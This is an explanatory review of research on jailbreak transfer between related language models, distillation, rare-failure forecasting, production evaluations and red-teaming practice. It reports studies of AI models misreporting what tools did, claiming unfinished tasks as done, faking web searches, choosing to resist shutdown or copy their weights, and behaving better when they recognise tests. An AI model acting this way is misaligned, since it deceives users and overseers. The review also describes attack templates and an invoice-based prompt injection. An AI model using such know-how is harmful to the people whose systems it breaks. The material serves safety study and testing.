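A jailbreak counts as reliable here if the model fails to refuse it at least nine times in ten. The last column compares attack templates, which are reusable framings that testers put around a forbidden request. It shows how often a template that beats another by 10 to 20 percentage points on the first model does worse than the other on the second.

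Starting a new pretraining run causes most of the drop in correlation, and changing the data as well makes little further difference. This order held in all 25 recipes. The same template, out of 91, was the best on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in 27% of pairs that shared only the data. Each template's score is based on 5 to 24 prompts, so some of the changes in which template was best are probably due to chance.

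Models that learned from different text still had a correlation of 0.779, partly because all the models, related or not, tend to refuse the plainest harmful requests and break under the strongest templates. To remove this common pattern, Chang and colleagues took 1,212 prompts that combine 300 requests with the 91 templates, and subtracted each template's general strength and each request's general difficulty. On these prompts, the gap in correlation between models from one run and models that share only data grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Models from one run therefore also share weaknesses to particular combinations of request and template.

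Chang and colleagues used non-refusal rates alone to match a model to its own pretraining run among all 75, and succeeded every time. A random set of 50 prompts was enough 98% of the time. The same method picked the right data recipe for only 24 of 50 models.

They also repeated one pretraining run with its original seed. The resulting models correlated with those from the original run, and with each other, at an average of 0.844, which is much closer to the figure for a new seed than to 0.984. Graphics processors don't always perform the steps of a calculation in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences that can grow over a long training run. A developer who wants a model with the same flaws therefore has to copy the weights rather than repeat the training.

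The training data mattered much more for how often jailbreaks succeeded than for which ones worked best. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in average non-refusal rates to the data recipe, with an uncertainty range of 12% to 70%. Better training text might therefore make jailbreaks succeed less often while hardly changing which ones work best.

### What this means for products built on one base model

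The experiment suggests that if two banks fine-tune copies of the same downloaded model, a jailbreak that works on one bank's chatbot has a good chance of working on the other's. But 0.984 is probably too high for real products. The models behind that figure differed only in the order of their post-training examples, whereas one bank might train its copy on mortgage questions and the other on fraud reports. Each bank would also add its own system prompt and filters.

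Some evidence suggests that flaws survive this kind of adaptation too. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that jailbreaks developed on a published model worked better on its fine-tuned versions than jailbreaks developed on unrelated models did.

The results also affect how much a developer can reuse its own tests. An old list of successful attacks is still a good guide to the model's weak points after a small change to post-training, but a much poorer one after a new pretraining run, even if the developer changed neither the training text nor the safety training. A developer that retests only the old attacks could see many of them fail and conclude that the new model is safer, when it may just have different weak points. Chang and colleagues suggest that each new pretraining run may need its own red teaming.

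### How far the experiment can be trusted

The models are tiny by commercial standards. Chang and colleagues found a similar gap in models with 150 million and 300 million weights, but three small sizes can't show what happens in models hundreds of times larger. Testing larger models is difficult because the comparison needs several complete pretraining runs on the same data, which takes a lot of computing. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project in which each run of a 7-billion-weight model took about 15,000 hours of processor time on A100 chips.

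All 150 models also share one family of designs and one public set of safety data. Replacing the safety data for three of the base models left the gap almost unchanged (0.178, compared with 0.175), so that dataset doesn't explain the result. But commercial developers use private safety data and further stages of training, so models from two different companies probably have less in common than those in the bottom row of the table, which went through identical safety training.

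The automatic judge made many mistakes. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, but an audit against human labels lowered the estimate to 27.8%. If the judge made the same mistakes on similar responses, it could have inflated the correlation between closely related models. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote each one. Their labels gave a gap of 0.156, while the judge's labels for the same responses gave 0.203. The gap is real for those four models but may be smaller than the judge's figures suggest.

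Chang and colleagues released the work as a preprint dated 27 October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to repeat it. But they published their code, the model weights and the judge's labels, which makes the results easier to check.

### Distillation between model families

Developers can also connect two lineages through distillation, in which they train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). It is a cheap way to give a small model some of a large one's abilities, but the student may also acquire the teacher's flaws.

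Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, first ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on each of 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the largest with 70 billion weights. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents harmless text, by checking how often both models place the same prompts close together. When two models were very similar, jailbreaks that were strong on one tended to work on the other. Results varied for less similar pairs, some of which also shared many jailbreaks.

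That is only a correlation, so the researchers also made models more similar on purpose. In three experiments, they trained a student model on the answers that a teacher model from a different family gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. The training data also included the student's own refusals of harmful requests, but nothing harmful from the teacher. The student and teacher became more similar in all three experiments, and jailbreaks that worked on the student worked on the teacher more often than before.

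A developer therefore can't prevent flaws from spreading just by removing harmful material from the teacher's answers. However, the test ran from student to teacher, so it shows that the two models' weaknesses overlapped more after distillation, rather than directly showing that the teacher's known flaws appeared in the student. Distillation within a family had almost no effect on similarity, perhaps because those models were already so alike.

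### Systemic Adversarial Robustness

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how many separate attacks it would take to break most of a market, which comparing models in pairs doesn't show. For a pool of *M* models and a chosen share of them to break, the pool's Systemic Adversarial Robustness (SAR) is *k*/*M*, where *k* is the smallest number of distinct inputs that together break at least that share.

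For a pool of 20 models and a target of 85%, the inputs must together break 17 models. If one input breaks ten models, another breaks seven of the rest, and no single input breaks 17 or more, the attacker needs two inputs and the SAR is 2/20, or 0.10. If no input breaks more than one model, the attacker needs 17 inputs and the SAR is 17/20, or 0.85. If no collection of inputs can reach the target, the SAR is 1 by definition. A low SAR means that the models share weaknesses.

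The usual attack success rate doesn't always show this difference. In both examples, an attacker might be able to break any model by tailoring an input to it, so the success rate could be 100% in each pool. But one attacker would need only two inputs, while the other would need a new one for every model.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on small programs that recognise handwritten digits. They trained 20 programs of varied designs on labels from a single teacher. Breaking 85% of the pool then took substantially fewer distinct attacks, although attacks on individual programs succeeded about as often as before. In this simple setting, sharing a teacher made the programs' weaknesses more alike.

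They then distilled two pools of language models, first on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and then on outputs from Claude. One pool had five Qwen models and one Llama model, and the other had eight models from five developers. The table gives the estimated SAR for breaking every model in the pool, with the average number of inputs in brackets.

| Pool | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1 and then Claude |
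|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 0.543 (3.26) | 0.512 (3.07) | 0.288 (1.73) |
| Eight models | 0.676 (5.41) | 0.509 (4.07) | 0.478 (3.82) |

DeepSeek-R1's outputs reduced the estimate by about 6% in the smaller pool and 25% in the larger one. Claude's outputs then reduced it by a further 44% in the smaller pool and 6% in the larger. Neither teacher is therefore clearly worse. The Claude stage always came second in this comparison, so the figures don't isolate the effect of Claude's outputs.

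Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also name this teacher inconsistently, calling it Claude Opus 4.6 in the abstract and main results but Claude Opus 4.5 in the introduction and appendix. The appendix also describes eight of the distilled models as trained on material "attributed to" Claude Opus 4.5, which doesn't confirm where the material came from. This makes it risky to draw conclusions about a particular version of Claude.

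### Why the SAR estimates are uncertain

For language models, finding the exact smallest set of inputs that breaks every model in a pool would take far too long. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead search for one input that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeat the search on the rest. If this search finds four inputs that together break every model, the true minimum can't be more than four, but it could be two. The published values are therefore upper bounds, and the pools may be breakable with fewer inputs than reported.

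This also complicates the comparison before and after distillation. Suppose two inputs were always enough to break a pool, but the search found a set of four before distillation and a set of three afterwards. The estimate would fall by a quarter only because good attacks had become easier to find, while the true value stayed at two. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saw the same trend with other search methods, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

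Distillation might also weaken each student in its own way. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that distillation meant to protect models against jailbreaks in several languages made them less safe. It also describes related experiments in which three kinds of distillation could all make models less safe. If every student becomes easier to break, an attacker will need fewer inputs to break every model in the pool, even if no student has copied a specific flaw.

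In a pool of ten small models, the SAR for breaking 85% of the pool fell by 15.0% after distillation, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. The larger fall in SAR suggests that some general weakening of the models doesn't fully explain the result. A better test would compare students of a single teacher with students that each had a different teacher, after the same amount of training.

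Another problem with the six-model pool is that, according to the appendix, its original members were base models without safety training, so they had few safeguards for a jailbreak to defeat. The eight-model pool started from post-trained models, so it is better evidence about commercial products.

### Shared mistakes are a different matter

Much larger studies have compared the ordinary mistakes of models from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

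On the first leaderboard, Helm, each question has three wrong answers, so two models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time. The real models agreed about 60% of the time. On the second, run by the company Hugging Face, most questions have ten options. Models guessing at random would agree 12.7% of the time, but the real models agreed 42.3% of the time.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more, and so did more accurate models. Using a statistical model of the Helm results, Kim and colleagues estimate that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they agree about 60% of the time. This rises to about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points. If this pattern continues, a bank that chooses the best models from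 two rival developers may get less variety than it expects.

The method may exaggerate the effect of accuracy. Some wrong answers are nearly right, and good models may choose them for sensible reasons. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer count as agreeing on an error. Multiple-choice questions are also very different from a conversation with a customer.

Later studies of other tasks have mostly had similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds that their errors have an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made similar errors when estimating quantities, but errors weren't distinguishably more alike among models from the same family.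 Shared ancestry may therefore matter less for estimation errors than for jailbreaks.

The average correlation between pairs of models can also lead to underestimates of how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all the models it tested were wrong on 3.0% of a set of hard questions, while a standard statistical model based on that average predicted 0.5%. According to the paper, this simple comparison overstates the gap, but a company that takes a vote among several models could still overestimate how well the vote protects it from errors.

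These results measure shared mistakes rather than shared vulnerabilities. Two banks' chatbots share a mistake if both give a customer the same wrong rule about inheritance tax, and a vulnerability if the same rewording gets both to recommend particular stocks. Mistakes can occur without an attacker and may come from misconceptions that are common in the training text, whereas a jailbreak has to get past safeguards, which differ between developers. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, models that had learned from the same text were only slightly more alike in their jailbreaks than models that hadn't. The 60% agreement on Helm therefore can't be used to estimate the chance that a jailbreak works on two companies' models.

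### Choosing a second model

Suppose a bank wants a backup in case someone finds a jailbreak for its chatbot. Another fine-tuned copy of the same base model would offer little protection, because fine-tuned models inherit much of their base model's vulnerability. A model from a separate pretraining run would offer better but still partial protection. Even among the small models that shared neither a pretraining run nor data, 58.7% of reliable jailbreaks carried over. The overlap between commercial models could be lower, since their developers use different safety training, or higher if both models learned from the same teacher model.

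The experiments support the theory that a shared model creates a shared weakness, and they also show that models from different companies can share weaknesses. The bank can find out who sells each model, but often not which base model or teacher it came from. So it would have to test the second model with the jailbreaks that worked on the first, and then look for new ones.

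## Forecasting studies: predicting rare failures from small tests

A bank that sends its chatbot 10,000 test questions and sees no failures still can't rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 3,300, because each test counts only as a pass or a fail. If the chatbot had a 1% chance of recommending a share in reply to one question and a one-in-a-billion chance in reply to another, it would probably pass both tests, but the first pass would be a near miss. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, use near misses to estimate how a model will behave on far more queries than anyone has tested.

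### From near misses to a forecast

The tester first estimates the elicitation probability, *p*, of each test query. The tester can do this by sending the query to the model many times and counting the unwanted responses. If 3 of 1,000 responses recommend a share, the estimate of *p* is 0.003. When the unwanted behaviour is one exact sentence, the tester can calculate *p* without sampling by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive piece of the sentence.

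The tester then converts each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. A probability can't follow a rising straight line indefinitely because it can't exceed 1, but the score can because it has no upper or lower limit. A *p* of 0.001 gives a score of −1.93, 0.01 gives −1.53 and 0.5 gives 0.37.

The tester then uses only the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score marks roughly the top 0.1% of queries and the tenth highest marks the top 1%. The tester plots the logarithm of these shares against the scores and fits a straight line. If *S* is the share of queries that score above *ψ*, the line is log *S* = *aψ* + *b*. The slope *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.

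To forecast the risk among *n* queries, the tester extends the line to the score *Q* that only one query in *n* exceeds. There *S* equals 1/*n*, so log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*. Since log(1/*n*) is −log *n*, this gives

*Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*,

and the corresponding probability is *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)). Jones and colleagues print the formula with the wrong sign on *b*. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the correct version.

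For example, suppose the top 1% of queries reach a *p* of 0.001 and the top 0.1% reach 0.01. Then −log *p* falls from 6.91 to 4.61, shrinking by a factor of 1.5 each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The slope *a* is about −5.68 and *b* is about −15.58.

| One query in | −log *p* | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.05 |
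| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 |
| 1 million | 1.36 | 0.26 |
| 1 billion | 0.40 | 0.67 |

In a test of 1,000 queries, the worst query would fail about 1% of the time. Among 100,000 queries, the worst would be forecast to fail about 13% of the time. With the wrong sign on *b*, the same calculation would give 99%.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. It shows that the maximum of a sample from many kinds of distribution settles into one of three patterns. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the line is approximately straight at the top end. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel pattern by analogy with the steady way language models improve during training. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

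### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities, which the table shows for two imaginary chatbots that each receive 10,000 queries. Chatbot A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each query. Chatbot B has a 63% chance of failing on one particular query and never fails on the rest.

| Measure | Definition | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The largest *p* among the *n* queries | 0.0001 | 0.63 |
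| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose *p* is above a chosen threshold, here 0.5 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Aggregate risk | 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ), the chance of at least one failure if each query gets one response | 63% | 63% |

The two chatbots are equally likely to fail at least once, but they need different repairs. Chatbot B's owner can look for the bad query and block it. Chatbot A has no bad query to block, so its owner has to change the model or check its responses. In their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that the aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high *p*.

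All three forecasts use the fitted line. The worst-query forecast is the value of *p* that the line gives for *n*. For behaviour frequency, the tester starts with a value of *p* and uses the line to find how often a query's *p* exceeds it. In the earlier example, about one query in 47 million has a *p* above 0.5. For aggregate risk, a computer draws many values of *p*, taking the ordinary ones from the test results and the extreme ones from the line.

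### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries requesting information about each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for larger sets, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. For worst-query risk, the larger sets had 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

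The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10, and an error of 2 means it was wrong by a factor of 100.

| Forecast | Average error, top-ten line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line clearly beats the baseline, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. So the method usually estimates the risk fairly well but is occasionally very wrong, and the tester can't tell in advance which forecasts will be far off.

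Forecasts improve with more test queries. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. With only 100 test queries, the forecast for 10,000 was slightly worse than the baseline's.

The direction of the error matters too. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on how to score such estimates, points out that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate causes false alarms or sends testers to the wrong place. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, an overestimate is the better error. The line underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

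In most of these experiments, "failure" meant producing one particular sentence, which is easy to measure but misses responses that give the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 responses to each query and counted those that contained a key term. The average error for worst-query risk was 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.47 when they assumed that the worst query in the test would also be the worst in deployment. When no test query had a *p* above 0.5 but a later one did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. But these forecasts extended to at most 10,000 queries, and a response can contain the key term and still be useless.

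The researchers also tested harmful behaviour that no attacker had asked for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and answered multiple-choice questions under them. One answer to each question had the assistant seek power, resist a shutdown or copy its own weights elsewhere. When no system prompt in the test set made the bad answer more likely than not, their method's average error in forecasting worst-query risk was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. For the share of system prompts that would make the bad answer more likely than not, the error was 1.05, compared with 4.10 for the baseline. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one score, their method and the baseline did about equally well. A model's choice between two written options may be a poor guide to what it does in a real task.

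A developer could also use the forecasts to plan its red teaming. Jones and colleagues considered a tester choosing between a few attacks written by an expensive model and many written by a cheap one. Over 223 comparisons, the forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, while always choosing the option that won more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the options truly differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. This is useful for saving money on tests, but the improvement in ordinary cases is small.

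None of the forecasts covered more than about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extending the line by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think the method would carry over, since this takes only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But a slight bend in the line could make the forecast badly wrong at a billion queries, even if it hardly matters at 90,000.

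### Measuring small probabilities more cheaply

The forecast requires good estimates of *p*, which take many samples when the behaviour is rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling so that they need fewer samples. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed adjustment to its internal activity, then sample responses from that version. To correct for the difference between the two models, they weight each harmful response by the probability that the original model would produce it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would.

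Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful response one time in ten, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to produce each of those responses. The tester samples 500 responses from the unsafe version and gets about 50 harmful ones. Each counts as 1/1,000 of a failure, for a total of 0.05 failures in 500 responses, or an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000. In experiments, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

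Angell and colleagues also found that testing one response per request can miss most of the harmful requests a model will sometimes comply with. They gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most probable response. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests. Qwen2.5-7B also complied with 1.6% on the first test, but with 63.9% on the second, so two models with the same result on a quick test may not be equally safe.

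Rewording a request also made a large difference, even with no attempt to defeat the safeguards. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times. For one request, the most harmful rewording raised the probability that the model Phi-4 would comply from about one in a million to almost one in five. A developer who measures *p* precisely for one wording may therefore still know little about how likely the model is to comply when a customer words the same request differently.

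Forecasts from these estimates fitted other queries well, but the test was fairly easy. Angell and colleagues randomly divided the rewordings into a test set and a deployment set, so different versions of the same request almost certainly appeared in both, and the deployment set was little more than twice as large. Their method also requires the model's weights, which outside testers don't have for models such as Claude, and relies on an automatic judge, whose mistakes directly affect the estimate.

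In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapt methods from statistical physics for similar purposes. They treat studying what rare outputs are like as a separate task from estimating how often they occur. Developers need both, since they can't work out what to repair from a probability alone.

### When the line is wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum note that the forecast assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the test results and that the test set includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures.

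The bank's chatbot shows how the second assumption can fail. Perhaps one customer in 10,000 pastes in a whole newspaper article before asking a question, and the chatbot then nearly always recommends a share. A random test of 1,000 questions will probably include no such message, though a million real questions would include about 100. A line fitted without these messages describes only the other customers, and a better statistical method wouldn't help if the ordinary questions contain no information about the unusual ones.

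Schwarzer and Niekum found errors of this kind with real users' prompts, which they selected from those marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The unwanted behaviour was a response that began with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

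Jones and colleagues' forecasts, by contrast, were more often too high. Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this to the way the method ranks the test results. It assumes that one query in 1,001 would reach the highest score among 1,000 queries, but on a logarithmic scale that score is, on average, rarer. This makes the line too steep and the forecast too high. But a rare kind of query lowers the forecast, and can easily lower it by more than the ranking error raises it, so a developer can't assume that the method will overestimate the risk.

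Their own solution is to train the model so that its failures become easier to predict. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60, though they had designed the game so that the original forecasts would usually be too low. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. A model's failures are also easy to predict if it fails reliably. When they left out the part of the method that discourages riskier behaviour, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

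### Tests built from real conversations

Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same source. That assumption is closer to true when a developer takes its test queries from real use. In December 2025, three OpenAI researchers described such tests, which they called production evaluations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, whose team includes all three, then compared forecasts from such tests with what happened after release in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

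In one study, researchers took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. A new model wrote the next response, and automatic graders checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of bad responses to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release. They then ran the same graders on the released model's real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5.

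The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, including the most and least accurate forecasts. The figures are bad responses per 100,000.

| Behaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misreports what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claims to have finished a task when it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
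| Produces hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presents facts as true when its own reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tools correctly predicted that the problem would triple. For the browser trick, the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It predicted that the rate would fall, but the rate tripled.

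Across three releases, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This partly reflects the fact that some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others, which the previous model's rates would also show. Williams and colleagues also compared their GPT-5.4 forecasts with the assumption that nothing would change. On the measure they had chosen in advance, the forecasts did no better overall, but they did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the changes a developer most needs to know about. In such cases the simulation also predicted the direction of change correctly 12 times out of 13, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts.

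Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026. They revised them in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the results, and later corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures. The revised forecasts weren't strictly made before release, but the team couldn't have adjusted them to fit the outcome.

Most of the largest errors came from testing in an imperfect copy of ChatGPT rather than from changes in what people asked. When the team ran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations, the model sometimes misbehaved at a different rate than it had in the real product. The team estimates that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy. Copying the product is hardest when the model uses tools, because a web page or a company's files may have changed since the original conversation.

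It also helps that real conversations don't look like tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

The bank can't rely on these results for its own chatbot, because the study left out conversations that reach OpenAI's models through the programming interface. It would have to repeat the exercise with its own customers' questions. OpenAI acknowledges that developers usually can't share private conversations with outside researchers, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat as a substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations,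 but they were accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones.

Such a simulation still can't find very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a disaster that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of a million. Even their check of 700,000 real conversations could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of about 1 in 35,000, and a fault at that rate would appear almost 29,000 times in a billion responses. They suggest oversampling the riskier conversations and correcting for this afterwards. A developer could also measure *p* for each real conversation and extrapolate from those values, which would combine realistic queries with a way to estimate failures too rare to appear in the sample.

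That would still leave out people who change their behaviour in response to the model. Jones and colleagues forecast attacks from a fixed source, but a real attacker who fails will try something else, and may eventually send a kind of query no past user has sent. OpenAI has started to turn failures from real incidents into adversarial tests, and reports that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in use. Such tests cover attacks and accidents that have already happened, so developers also have to search for new ones.

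## Adversarial testing by developers and vendors before release

Developers use red teaming to find new failures. People or programs play attackers, or ordinary customers who run into trouble, and change their approach after each response from the system. The results depend heavily on what the testers try, which version of the system they attack, and how they judge whether an attempt succeeded.

### A red-team exercise from start to finish

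The red team first writes a threat model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines this as a description of the system, its relevant weaknesses and the situations in which they might appear, including the people involved. CSET compares red teaming to a bank hiring people to break into its vault. The bank would give the testers lockpicks and rope if it worried about cat burglars, but personnel files if it worried about a con artist talking an employee into opening the vault, because lockpicks would only make the employee suspicious.

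For a bank's chatbot, the threat model might describe a fraudster who plants text in an invoice to make the chatbot reveal a customer's account details. The team would then focus its testing on uploaded documents. Even if it found no problems there, the bank would not know whether the chatbot flatters customers.

Next, the bank decides what access to give the testers. If they use the finished app, they see what a customer sees, including the effect of the filters. If they get the model without its filters, they learn what it could do if the filters failed. Developers often remove safeguards to test for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company runs such tests without its usual safety classifiers and monitoring because it wants to measure the underlying model.

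The testers then enter inputs, read the responses and decide what to try next. They repeat promising inputs many times. A person or program scores each attempt as a success or failure.

Testers can report their results in several forms. A full log of inputs and responses shows what went wrong, but CSET warns that it can quickly become too long to use. An attack success rate is easy to compare between models, but doesn't show whether the successful attempts were embarrassing or dangerous.

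The red team that tests a product may not be the group that decides whether to release it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) explains that Microsoft's red team only identifies risks and leaves the repairs to the product teams. The red team can then attack the repaired version, and Microsoft repeated this cycle several times for its Phi-3 models. CSET notes that red teaming has few established standards, so each company largely decides for itself how low the attack success rate must be before release.

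### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

Two papers from 2022 are the usual starting point for red teaming language models. Ganguli and colleagues studied human testers, who are inventive and tend to write the kinds of things real users write. Perez and colleagues had one language model write the attacks, another respond, and an automatic evaluator pick out the attacks that succeeded. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes the two methods as complementary, because programs can cover more situations and find examples that people miss.

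Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team tested over 100 products, including models, assistants and plug-ins, in more than 80 operations. In 2021 it mostly looked for ordinary security holes. After ChatGPT appeared, Microsoft started connecting models to databases and other software and letting them act for users, which gave attackers more ways in. The team also began to test more often for harmful content. Eventually there was too much to test entirely by hand, so the team built PyRIT, a tool that automates part of the work.

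Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with the harm they want to prevent and work back to the ways it could happen. The same model might help a novelist with a plot and a hospital with patient records, but a mistake in the hospital could do much more damage.

The red team also found that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones. Academic researchers can calculate attacks from a model's weights, but most commercial systems don't give attackers the weights, and careful wording takes less effort. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to fool the model. In a product that processed videos, the red team found a weakness in an outdated piece of ordinary software, which the product team then updated and cut off from the network.

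A more capable model can be easier to attack. The larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following users' instructions, which Bullwinkel and colleagues think may also make models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. But safety training can work beyond the cases it covers. The Phi-3.5 models were post-trained only in English, yet they resisted jailbreaks surprisingly well in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch too.

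Microsoft's testers also act as users who mean no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who didn't ask for it than when an attacker works to get it. In one of their case studies, testers checked an image generator for gender bias by describing everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without stating anyone's gender. They generated 50 images from each description and recorded the genders by hand.

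One picture of a female secretary isn't evidence of a fault, so the testers had to look for a pattern. The paper shows four of the images but gives no totals. With 50 images, the testers could detect a strong stereotype but not measure it precisely. If 40 of the 50 secretaries were women, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues think that nobody will ever finish securing AI systems, and that developers should aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth to the attacker. This approach works well against fraudsters, who want to make money, but less well against people who want to cause damage whatever it costs. The paper is good evidence about what goes wrong in real products, but because it doesn't report how many flaws the team found or how many the product teams fixed, it is weak evidence about how much safer red teaming made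 those products.

### How automated tools work

An automated red-teaming tool usually has four parts. A generator supplies test inputs, either taken from a fixed list or written by a language model. The tool sends each input to the target, which is the model or product under test. A scorer classifies whether the response is a failure, and the tool puts the results in a report. In some tools, the generator also receives the score and uses it to write a better attack.

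Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA used this loop to train a generator from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model received a low reward for output with no usable attack, a slightly higher reward for a failed attack, and a high reward for a successful one. After training, its attacks worked more often than the original model's, even for kinds of failure that the researchers had left out of training.

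A generator trained like this produces whatever its scorer rewards. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that one trained with an ordinary content filter might only learn to provoke swearing. Such filters also tend to miss newer problems, like a model writing malware or leaking private data, because their training data includes few examples of these risks.

CSET examined 23 red-teaming tools, 18 of which could test a model directly. More than half used AI scorers, and none had built-in support for human scoring. The tools' documentation did not cover how reliable the AI scores were. The table compares four tools that developers use.

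| Tool | Owner or maintainer | What it tests | Who uses it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
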